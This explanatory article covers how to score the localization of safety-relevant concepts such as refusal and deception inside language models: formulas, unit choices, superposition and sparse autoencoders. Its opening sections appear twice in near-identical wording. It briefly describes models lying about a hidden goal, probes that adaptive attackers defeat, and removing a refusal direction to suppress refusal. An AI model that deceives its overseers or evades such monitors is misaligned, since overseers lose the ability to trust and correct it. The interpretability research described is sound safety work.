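# How to measure how localized a safety-relevant concept is inside a neural network

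## What a localization score is and why safety researchers want one

A localization score is a number that describes how a concept is spread across the parts of a neural network. It is high when a few parts carry most of the concept and low when many parts each carry a little. In AI safety, the concepts include refusal (a chatbot declining to help with a weapon, for example) and deception. Researchers usually summarize the result by calling the concept "localized" or "distributed".

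Researchers use "localized" to describe very different findings. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which transplanted weights between models, traced refusal mostly to one kind of component, the feed-forward blocks, and repeatedly to layers 8 to 11. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined individual neurons in ten models that handle both text and images, and found 48 to 130 "safety neurons" in each, about 0.01 per cent of the total. Four layers of a mid-sized language model can hold over fifty thousand neurons, so "localized" can mean a hundred neurons or hundreds of times as many.

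### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while the feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

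h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the token's starting vector. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.) This sum is what makes talk of shares sensible at all: if the final vector is a total, one can ask how much of it came from each component.

Neurons sit inside the MLP. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a "key" and a "value". How well the residual stream matches the key determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the neuron adds its value vector to the stream in proportion to that strength. The strength of firing is the neuron's activation, though people also use "activations" for any of the intermediate numbers in a network, including the residual stream.

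A direction is a vector in the space of all possible activations. If a concept corresponds to a direction, then the further the stream points that way, the more strongly the concept is present. A direction usually involves many neurons. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) averages what each neuron adds to the stream over a response, then measures how far that average points along the refusal direction. Neurons with a large positive value count as safety neurons.

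Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them awkward units to count. Researchers therefore also train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into learned features, ideally with one concept per feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture, but features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

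### What it means to represent refusal or deception

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. There is less agreement about when a network represents a concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper drops the third criterion. The second matters most for localization, because information can be decodable from a place, meaning that a simple classifier can predict it from the activations there, even if the model doesn't use it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) distinguishes decodability from necessity, which holds when removing a component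 reliably damages the behaviour.

Refusal does well on the criterion of use. *Minionese* (2026) recounts how Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 2024 by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Work from 2025 found whole families of directions that can all control refusal, and a separate direction for recognizing that a request is harmful. Barez and colleagues accordingly warn that finding one working direction doesn't show that refusal has no other representation.

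Deception is harder, because the ordinary meaning includes an intent to mislead. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) instead look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. In one test, they used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other as a lie. Using only the activations, their classifier ranked a lie above an honest denial 99.5 per cent of the time, so something inside does track the difference. But a localization score based on data like these measures only knowing falsehoods. It doesn't cover misleading someone with true statements, which may well look different inside the network.

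### Editing and watching

If refusal, or knowledge of how to make a toxin, sits in a few units, someone could change or delete those units and leave the rest of the model alone. This is the hope behind editing. But *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that most methods for making a model forget alter parameters that general ability also uses, and that later training tends to undo the removal.

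The cleanest approach is to build the localization in from the start. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some neurons and attention heads for a topic before training, and blocked labelled examples of that topic from changing anything else. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. In a small model that learned English and Spanish, the part reserved for Spanish was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons per layer. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the deleted biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. General learning became about 6 per cent slower, which seems acceptable. But this method requires training from scratch. In an existing model, researchers first have to find out whether the concept is localized and, if so, where.

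Researchers also hope to monitor safety-relevant concepts as a model runs. They can do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a concept. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a single layer from the middle of Google's model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation. It matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost, but did little against attackers who adapt. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed. Probes are also attractive for detecting deception because a lie may show up in the activations even if it leaves no trace in the output.

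Monitoring depends less on localization than editing does. A probe only needs the concept to be readable at one location, and the concept may be readable at many others. The deception probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spaced from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a case where monitoring worked although seven attempts to localize the behaviour inside the model found no stable, compact target.

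### From a network to a number

Researchers compute every localization score in the same four steps, whether or not they spell them out. They choose the units, assign each unit a share of the concept, apply a formula to the shares, and compare the result with a baseline.

Suppose the units are four attention heads, and ablating (removing or neutralizing) the first lowers the model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 35 percentage points, while ablating any one of the others lowers it by 5. The effects add up to 50 points, so the profile, which lists each head's share of that total, is 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. Methods that assign each unit a part of a behaviour, such as ablation, are called attribution methods.

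Now the formula. For the Gini index, sort the shares from smallest to largest and plot the running total against the fraction of units counted so far. This is the Lorenz curve, and here it passes through 10, 20, 30 and 100 per cent. With equal shares it would be a straight diagonal, and the Gini index is twice the area between the two. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give an equivalent sum, which for N units with sorted shares p₁ to p_N reads

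G = 1 − 2 Σ p_k (N − k + ½) / N.

Our profile gives 1 − 2 × (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.45. The other common formulas skip the sorting:

| Measure | Formula | 70/10/10/10 | Four equal shares | One unit has everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | see above | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Shannon entropy, H | −Σ p ln p | 0.94 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Theil index | ln N − H | 0.45 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Exponential of entropy | exp(H) | 2.6 | 4 | 1 |
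| Participation ratio | 1 / Σp² | 1.9 | 4 | 1 |

Entropy, its exponential and the participation ratio fall as a concept becomes more localized, so they must be reversed before they can serve as localization scores. The Gini and Theil indices both equal 0.45 by coincidence. With four units, the Gini index can't exceed 0.75, so 0.45 is 60 per cent of its maximum but only about a third of the Theil index's maximum.

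Whether a Gini index of 0.45 is high depends on the baseline, which people often leave out. If a total is split into four parts at random, with every split equally likely, the Gini index averages 0.375. Compared with that, 0.45 is unremarkable, even though one head has seven times the share of any other.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses subspaces (bundles of directions) as its units. It swaps in a subspace's activations from another input, measures how much the output changes, and summarizes the effects with the Gini index. Its baseline is a judgment made by looking at raw tables, which led it to count an index above 0.6 as good and one below 0.3 as showing no significant concentration. In one example, with the same network, units and formula, the index was 0.46 for the raw effects, 0.22 after dividing each effect by the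 size of its subspace, and 0.52 after dividing by the subspace's variance. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which ranks the features that a fact runs through, warns that a localization can be wrong and still look convincing. I think reporting only "Gini 0.52" carries that risk.

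## What a localization score is and why safety researchers want one

A localization score is a single number that measures how concentrated a concept is within a neural network. It is high when a few parts of the network carry most of the concept and low when many parts each carry a little. In AI safety, the concepts of interest include refusal (a chatbot declining to help with, say, a weapon) and deception. Researchers usually summarize the result by calling the concept "localized" or "distributed".

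Researchers use "localized" to describe very different findings. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which transplanted weights between models, traced refusal mostly to the feed-forward blocks, one kind of component, and repeatedly to layers 8 to 11. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searched ten models that handle both text and images, and found 48 to 130 "safety neurons" in each, about 0.01 per cent of the total. Four layers of a mid-sized language model can contain over fifty thousand neurons, so "localized" can mean a hundred neurons or hundreds of times as many.

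### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while the feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

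h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the token's starting vector. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.) This sum is what makes talk of shares sensible at all: if the final vector is a total, one can ask how much of it came from each component.

Neurons sit inside the MLP. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a "key" and a "value". How well the residual stream matches the key determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the neuron adds its value vector to the stream in proportion. This strength is the neuron's activation, though people also use "activations" for any of the intermediate numbers in a network, including the residual stream.

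A direction is a vector in the space of all possible activations. If a concept corresponds to a direction, the further the stream extends that way, the more strongly the concept is present. A direction usually involves many neurons. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) connects neurons to directions by taking what each neuron adds to the stream, averaging it over a response, and measuring how far the average extends along the refusal direction. Neurons with a large positive value count as safety neurons.

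Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them awkward units to count. Researchers therefore also train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into learned features, ideally with one concept per feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture, but features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

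### What it means to represent refusal or deception

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. People disagree about when a network represents a concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper drops the third criterion. The second matters most for localization, because information can be decodable from a place, meaning that a simple classifier can predict it from the activations there, even if the model doesn't use it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) distinguishes decodability from necessity, which holds when removing a component reliably damages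 the behaviour.

Refusal does well on the criterion of use. *Minionese* (2026) recounts how Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 2024. Removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. The direction is the average activation on prompts that a model refuses minus the average on prompts it complies with. Work from 2025 found families of directions that can all control refusal, and a separate direction for recognizing that a request is harmful. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that finding one direction that works doesn't show that refusal has no other representation.

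Deception is harder, because the ordinary meaning includes an intent to mislead. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid this by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. In one test, two models both denied having the same hidden goal, but one of them was lying. Using only the activations, their classifier ranked a lie above an honest denial 99.5 per cent of the time, so something in the activations tracks the difference. But a localization score based on data like these applies only to knowing falsehoods, not to misleading someone with true statements, which may well look different inside the network.

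### Editing and watching

Model editing relies on the hope that refusal, or knowledge of how to make a toxin, sits in a few units that someone could change or delete while leaving the rest of the model alone. However, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that most methods for making a model forget alter parameters that general ability also uses, and that the removal often doesn't survive later training.

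The cleanest approach is to build the localization in from the start. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some neurons and attention heads for a topic before training, and blocked labelled examples of that topic from changing anything else. After training, they set the reserved part to zero to remove the topic. In a small model that learned English and Spanish, the part reserved for Spanish was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons per layer. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the deleted biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. General learning became about 6 per cent slower, which seems acceptable. But this method requires training from scratch. In an existing model, researchers first have to find out whether the concept is localized and, if so,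 where.

Researchers also hope to monitor models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a concept. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read a single layer from the middle of Google's model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model already computes those activations, so a probe adds little computation. The best probes performed about as well as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that Google has since deployed. However, they did little against attackers who adapt. Probes are also attractive for detecting deception because a lie may be detectable in the activations even when the output shows no sign of it.

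Monitoring depends less on localization than editing does. A probe only needs the concept to be readable at one location, though it may also be readable at many others. The deception probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spaced from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a case where monitoring worked even though seven attempts to localize the behaviour inside the model found no stable, compact target.

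### From a network to a number

Researchers compute every localization score in the same four steps, whether or not they state them. They choose the units, assign each unit a share of the concept, put the shares into a formula, and compare the result with a baseline.

For example, the units might be four attention heads. Suppose ablating (removing or neutralizing) the first head lowers the model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 35 percentage points, and ablating any one of the other three lowers it by 5. The effects add up to 50 points, and the profile is each head's share of that total: 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. Methods that assign each unit a part of a behaviour are called attribution methods, and ablation is one of them.

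Now the formula. For the Gini index, sort the shares from smallest to largest and plot the running total against the fraction of units counted so far. This is the Lorenz curve, and here it passes through 10, 20, 30 and 100 per cent. With equal shares it would be a straight diagonal, and the Gini index is twice the area between the two. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give an equivalent sum, which for N units with sorted shares p_1 to p_N reads

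G = 1 − 2 Σ p_k (N − k + ½) / N.

The example gives 1 − 2 × (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.45. The other common formulas skip the sorting:

| Measure | Formula | 70/10/10/10 | Four equal shares | One unit has everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | see above | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Shannon entropy, H | −Σ p ln p | 0.94 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Theil index | ln N − H | 0.45 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Exponential of entropy | exp(H) | 2.6 | 4 | 1 |
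| Participation ratio | 1 / Σp² | 1.9 | 4 | 1 |

Entropy, its exponential and the participation ratio fall as a concept becomes more localized, so they must be reversed before they can serve as localization scores. The Gini and Theil indices both equal 0.45 by coincidence. With four units, the Gini index can't exceed 0.75, so 0.45 is 60 per cent of its maximum but only about a third of the Theil index's maximum.

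Whether a Gini index of 0.45 is high depends on the baseline. Splitting a total into four parts at random, with every split equally likely, gives an average index of 0.375. Compared with that average, 0.45 is unremarkable, even though one head has seven times the share of any other.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) illustrates these steps. It takes subspaces (bundles of directions) as its units, measures how much the output changes when a subspace's activations are replaced with those from another input, and summarizes the effects with the Gini index. For a baseline, it relies on visual inspection of some raw tables, counting an index above 0.6 as good and seeing no significant concentration below 0.3. In one example, with the same network, units and formula, the index was 0.46 for the raw effects, 0.22 after dividing each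 effect by the dimension of its subspace, and 0.52 after dividing by the variance. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which ranks the features involved in processing a fact, warns that a localization can be wrong and still look convincing, and a Gini index reported to two decimals without further context can mislead in the same way.

### Where the formulas come from

These formulas were first developed in other fields. The economist Max Lorenz drew his curve in 1905 to study the distribution of wealth, and the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published his index in 1912. Half a century later, the econometrician Henri Theil built an inequality index from Shannon's entropy, which comes from communication theory. Ecologists had a related problem, because a forest may contain forty species yet consist almost entirely of three. They converted entropy and the sum of squared shares into an effective number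 of species, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same value. Similarly, the example has 2.6 effective heads by entropy and 1.9 by squared shares.

Neuroscientists came to the subject through sparse coding, the hypothesis that the brain represents people, objects and places with a small number of strongly active neurons. One of their standard measures, from Treves and Rolls, amounts to the participation ratio divided by the number of items. It averaged 0.34 for certain cells in the macaque hippocampus. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015) used the proportion of stimuli that activate a neuron, and estimated a mean of about one in a thousand for the human medial temporal lobe. The species differ, but *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) argues that the formulas alone can produce very different values whenever neurons are not simply on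 or off.

In signal processing, Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, four of them from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality, and only the Gini index met all six. In language-model research, *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) cites them for the Gini index, which it uses to show how far the disagreement between two models is concentrated in a few tokens. Borrowing the index this way has a weakness, because a head's share of refusal, unlike a household's income, depends on the attribution method used to compute it.

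### Three claims in one word

Calling a concept localized may mean that few units carry it, that those units carry little else, or that changing them is enough to change the behaviour. A localization score is direct evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the other two.

Neuroscientists distinguish sparseness, which is how few neurons respond to a stimulus, from the selectivity of each neuron across stimuli. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared both in monkeys and in two image-recognition networks. The networks were about as sparse as the monkey neurons, but their selectivity exceeded their sparseness, while the reverse was true in the monkeys. The same distinction matters when editing a language model. The profile 70/10/10/10 describes how refusal divides among four heads, but not what else those heads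 do. The head with the 70% share might handle only refusal, or it might also track who is speaking in a dialogue, in which case deleting it would be a bad idea. The localization score is 0.45 in both cases. Researchers call this sharing of units between a concept and other abilities entanglement, and measuring it takes separate experiments.

A high score also doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. Shares always add up to 1, so the profile doesn't show how large the total effect is. If ablating the four heads had lowered refusal by 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 points, every number in the table would have been the same, but deleting all four would have barely reduced refusal. The safety neurons in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* are a real but less extreme example. Ablating them cut refusal by 9 to 33 per cent, so most of it remained, and some of the models mainly lost their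 stock phrases for refusing.

Sometimes a few units do control a behavior. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that make it follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons mostly gave values near zero. The researchers then kept the six, plus four neurons that matter on a large fraction of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers. The median was 0.053. This is about as clear as such results get, but it concerns a point of grammar, and the rest of the model was still running. Removing any one of the six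 did almost no damage, so removing neurons one at a time would have assigned each of them a share close to zero.

The components shown to control a behaviour may also not be the only ones that can. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about activation patching, which swaps activations between runs. A patching experiment can show that changing some components shifts the output, while changing others could shift it equally well. Control can also involve many neurons. Removing the refusal direction suppresses refusal, but that one direction may draw on thousands of neurons, so whether the finding looks localized or distributed can depend on whether we count directions or neurons.

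## Choosing the units: neurons, heads, layers, directions or learned features

The choice of unit can change a localization score more than the choice of formula. Suppose a concept direction has equal weight on all 4,096 neurons in a layer. If we count neurons, each has a share of 1/4,096 and the Gini index is 0. The same layer can also be described using 4,096 perpendicular directions, one of which is the concept direction. That direction then has a share of 1 and the others have 0, so the Gini index is 1 − 1/4,096, or about 0.9998, the highest value possible with that many units. Switching to another formula wouldn't help, because every measure puts these two profiles of the same network at opposite ends of its scale.

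The shares here are squared weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared weights add up to the same total whichever perpendicular axes one picks, so rotating the axes only changes how that total divides. With two axes, a direction at angle θ to the first has shares cos²θ and sin²θ, and its Gini index is |cos 2θ| / 2. That is 0.5 at 0°, 0.25 at 30° and 0 at 45°. With more axes, some rotation turns any profile into any other, so no inequality measure is safe:

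| Axes for the same direction | Gini | Theil | exp(H) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 4,096 neurons | 0 | 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Random perpendicular axes (typical values) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,970 | 1,370 |
| Axes that include the direction | 0.9998 | 8.32 | 1 | 1 |

Random axes give roughly 0.64 for any direction whatsoever. That might look like moderate localization, but it contains no information about the concept.

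Counting directions can also be circular. If researchers pick the direction that best separates two sets of prompts and then build their axes around it, the concept will occupy one unit by construction. To establish that the concept is a single direction, they also have to show that the other directions contribute little. Whether that is true of refusal is still debated.

### Neurons, heads and layers

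The architecture defines a model's neurons, heads and layers, so two research groups studying the same model will count the same units once they choose the same level. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts either 234 components (heads and MLP blocks) or 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. With learned features from sparse autoencoders, between 10,700 and 31,100 units have a nonzero effect on any one example.

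The Gini index can change greatly with the choice of unit. The six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B follow "an" with a vowel sit in six different layers. If they share the effect equally, the index is 0.99999 over all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model, 0.81 over its 32 layers, and 0 over just the six layers involved. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work on a group of 28 neurons for addition, all in layer 18. The neuron-level index for that group is practically the same as for the six neurons, but the index over the model's layers is 0.97 instead of 0.81. Merging units into equal-sized groups can lower the Gini index or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

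The right level depends on what someone plans to change in the network. Someone who wants to retrain a single layer needs the layer score, while someone who wants to delete neurons needs the neuron score.

Shilov and colleagues searched for recurring groups of up to 128 neurons and tested them on ten million new prompts. For 10.3 per cent of the prompts, some group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. The figure fell to 3.3 per cent when they required this for at least twelve layers. The remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

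### Superposition and privileged axes

One reason to expect spreading is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn demonstrate this with a toy network trained to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and then reconstruct them. The features came in two groups of 20, and no two features from the same group were ever active together. The network recovered 94 per cent of the variance. Features within a group had overlapping directions, but the two groups occupied perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces.

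This makes sense because features that never occur together can share space without being confused. But at most 12 of the 40 features can have an axis to themselves, so most must look distributed when the units are axes, however simple the features are. Each feature sits in exactly one unit when the units are subspaces. A low localization score over neurons may therefore reflect how crowded the layer is as much as anything about the concept.

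Neurons still have an advantage as units, because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating the activations before that step would change what the network computes, so researchers call these axes a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama-3.1-8B match a verb to its subject ("the parents are", not "the parents is") when every other unit stays at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, even though the output is a linear transformation of the activations and carries largely the same information. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, a set as compact as the one found with sparse autoencoder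 features.

Neurons are only partly privileged as units, because a concept need not line up with a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as those of a learned feature, but its weaker activations mix several topics. A concept can therefore look more localized if we count only strong activations than if we count all of them.

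The residual stream has no such built-in axes. Once the rescaling weights are folded into neighbouring matrices, rotating the stream and applying the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *ARO* to explain why rotating the updates speeds up training. Because of the same symmetry, a Gini index over residual-stream coordinates could differ between two models that behave identically on every input.

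In practice the coordinates aren't quite arbitrary, because Adam, the standard training algorithm, scales its updates separately for each parameter. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) fitted the same small matrix problem in rotated and unrotated axes. Plain gradient descent gave the same answer up to rounding error, but Adam's answer changed by about a third of its size. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traced unusually large coordinates in transformers' hidden states to Adam and similar algorithms, and nearly eliminated these large values by running the algorithm in rotated axes.

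This is weak support for using those coordinates as units. If a few coordinates are very large on every input, almost any concept may get a high score because of the training algorithm.

### Learned features and the size of the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find units that match concepts. But the user chooses how many features the autoencoder may learn (its dictionary size), and the features change with that number. The best-known effect is feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work in which one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

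Suppose the shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent from the earlier example belong to features, and a larger dictionary splits the biggest into seven equal parts, giving ten features with 10 per cent each. The Gini index drops from 0.45 to 0, and the effective number by entropy rises from 2.6 to 10. But a larger dictionary also contains features for unrelated things. Counting 90 of these, each with a share of zero, raises the Gini index to 0.9 and leaves the effective number at 10. By the Gini index, the same dictionary can make a concept look more distributed or more localized, depending on whether the unused features count.

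Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction of the activations improved. Some features added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others were versions of features it already had. Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. A small dictionary might have three colour features and three shape features, so a blue square activates two. A larger one might have one feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary makes "blue square" more localized but spreads "blue" from one feature to three.

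*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. It also describes feature absorption, where a general feature stops responding to cases that a specialized feature handles. For example, a "punctuation" feature might stop responding to question marks, which would lower its measured share of the concept even though the model treats punctuation as before.

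*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. The method models activations as sums of a few parts, and it will break up a general concept whether or not the network represents one. If so, splitting is not evidence that the model has only the specific concepts.

Retraining the dictionary also changes the units. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 (about 30 per cent) had a close match in a second training run that differed only in its random seed. In a dictionary of a million features, 22,000 (about 2 per cent) did. Many of the recurring features were essentially single neurons. But a matched neuron typically had two features, often one for each sign of its activation,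 so even among recurring features the count can double without any new concept.

Learned features can pick out very specific concepts for which neurons may be useless. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best feature's strongest activation was on the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. But many learned features don't correspond to an obvious concept, so the number of features doesn't tell us the number of concepts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked whether each feature promotes a coherent cluster of words, and only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed. The exact fraction depends on their thresholds, and a feature that fails may still do something useful, such as directing attention.

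### Units of unequal size

Neurons in a layer are at least all the same size. Subspaces aren't, and the Gini values of 0.46, 0.22 and 0.52 mentioned earlier came from one set of measurements on subspaces of 32 to 192 dimensions. Huang and Hahn gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences, such as one where Mary and John visit a store and John then hands a drink to someone. The next word should be "Mary". They replaced one subspace's activations with those from a version with the first two names swapped, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. Three of the eleven subspaces show what happened:

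| Dimensions | Variance (thousands) | Raw effect | Effect per 1,000 dimensions | Effect per 1,000 units of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.3 | 1.48 | 7.7 | 4.95 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 11.9 | 3.85 |
| 32 | 10.7 | 0.22 | 6.8 | 0.02 |
| **Gini over all eleven** | | **0.46** | **0.22** | **0.52** |

The largest subspace has 28 per cent of the total effect, but it also has a quarter of the dimensions. Dividing each subspace's effect by its number of dimensions removes most of that lead and ranks the 64-dimensional subspace first. Dividing by variance then ranks the smallest subspace last, because it contains almost 80 per cent of all the variance.

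The three versions measure different things. The raw effect is useful to someone who plans to replace or remove whole subspaces and wants to know how much of the behaviour each would affect. But a partition can score well on it simply by having one enormous subspace. The effect per dimension shows whether information is more concentrated in some subspaces than their size alone would predict. A partition can still score well on this version by packing most of the variance into a few dimensions, which makes them dense in every kind of information. Dividing by variance corrects for this by measuring how much a subspace affects this behaviour relative to everything else it represents.

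Differences in unit size alone can produce most of an apparent concentration. When Huang and Hahn cut the residual stream into blocks of consecutive coordinates, one test gave a raw Gini index of 0.33 but only 0.05 per dimension. Their own method learns a rotation that makes the subspaces as independent as possible. In the "Mary" test, it scored 0.71, 0.72 and 0.83 on the three versions of the index, which is much more convincing because all three agree. In another test the versions disagreed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.70 on two of them but 0.38 per unit of variance. The researchers also picked the best of 24 settings using the average of these same scores, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, so the results are probably somewhat too high.

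### Directions ranked by variance

Another way to get units without training a dictionary is to take the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance each accounts for. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) computed the covariance from the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next word. Their directions therefore describe how the vocabulary's output vectors vary, not how the activations vary.

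They studied 17 base models with 27 concepts each, such as verb forms, grammatical contrasts and translations between languages. For each concept, they averaged the difference in final-layer activations between paired words. They squared the resulting direction's component along each eigenvector to get a share, then plotted the cumulative share against the cumulative variance, starting with the highest-variance eigenvector. They call the signed area between this curve and the diagonal the "Gini deviation". A negative value means the concept lies mostly in low-variance directions, which they call "anti-concentration".

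The name is confusing because an anti-concentrated concept can be perfectly localized. The ordinary Gini index sorts units by their shares, but Gini deviation sorts them by variance. If a concept lay entirely along the eigenvector with the least variance, its ordinary Gini index would be close to 1 and its Gini deviation would be as negative as possible. Gini deviation shows where a concept falls in the variance ordering, but gives very little information about how many directions it uses.

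The average deviation was −0.282, and it was negative in all 17 models. However, random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28. A random direction spreads its shares about evenly over the eigenvectors, while most of the variance is in the first few, so the curve falls below the diagonal even when the direction represents no concept. The concepts were further toward the low-variance end than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models, and the average difference over all 17 was 0.082. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. The effect seems real in most models, but it is much smaller than the average deviation of −0.282.

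The sign also depends on the source of the concept direction. When Acharya and colleagues built directions from the words' output vectors in the unembedding instead of from activations, the average deviation in four models was about +0.07, compared with −0.10 for random word pairs. The same concepts, measured along the same axes, moved to the high-variance end. The researchers tested only word-level concepts and leave open whether a concept such as honesty would behave the same way. Still, anyone who keeps only the highest-variance directions as units, a common way to simplify activations, could discard much of a concept before computing a score.

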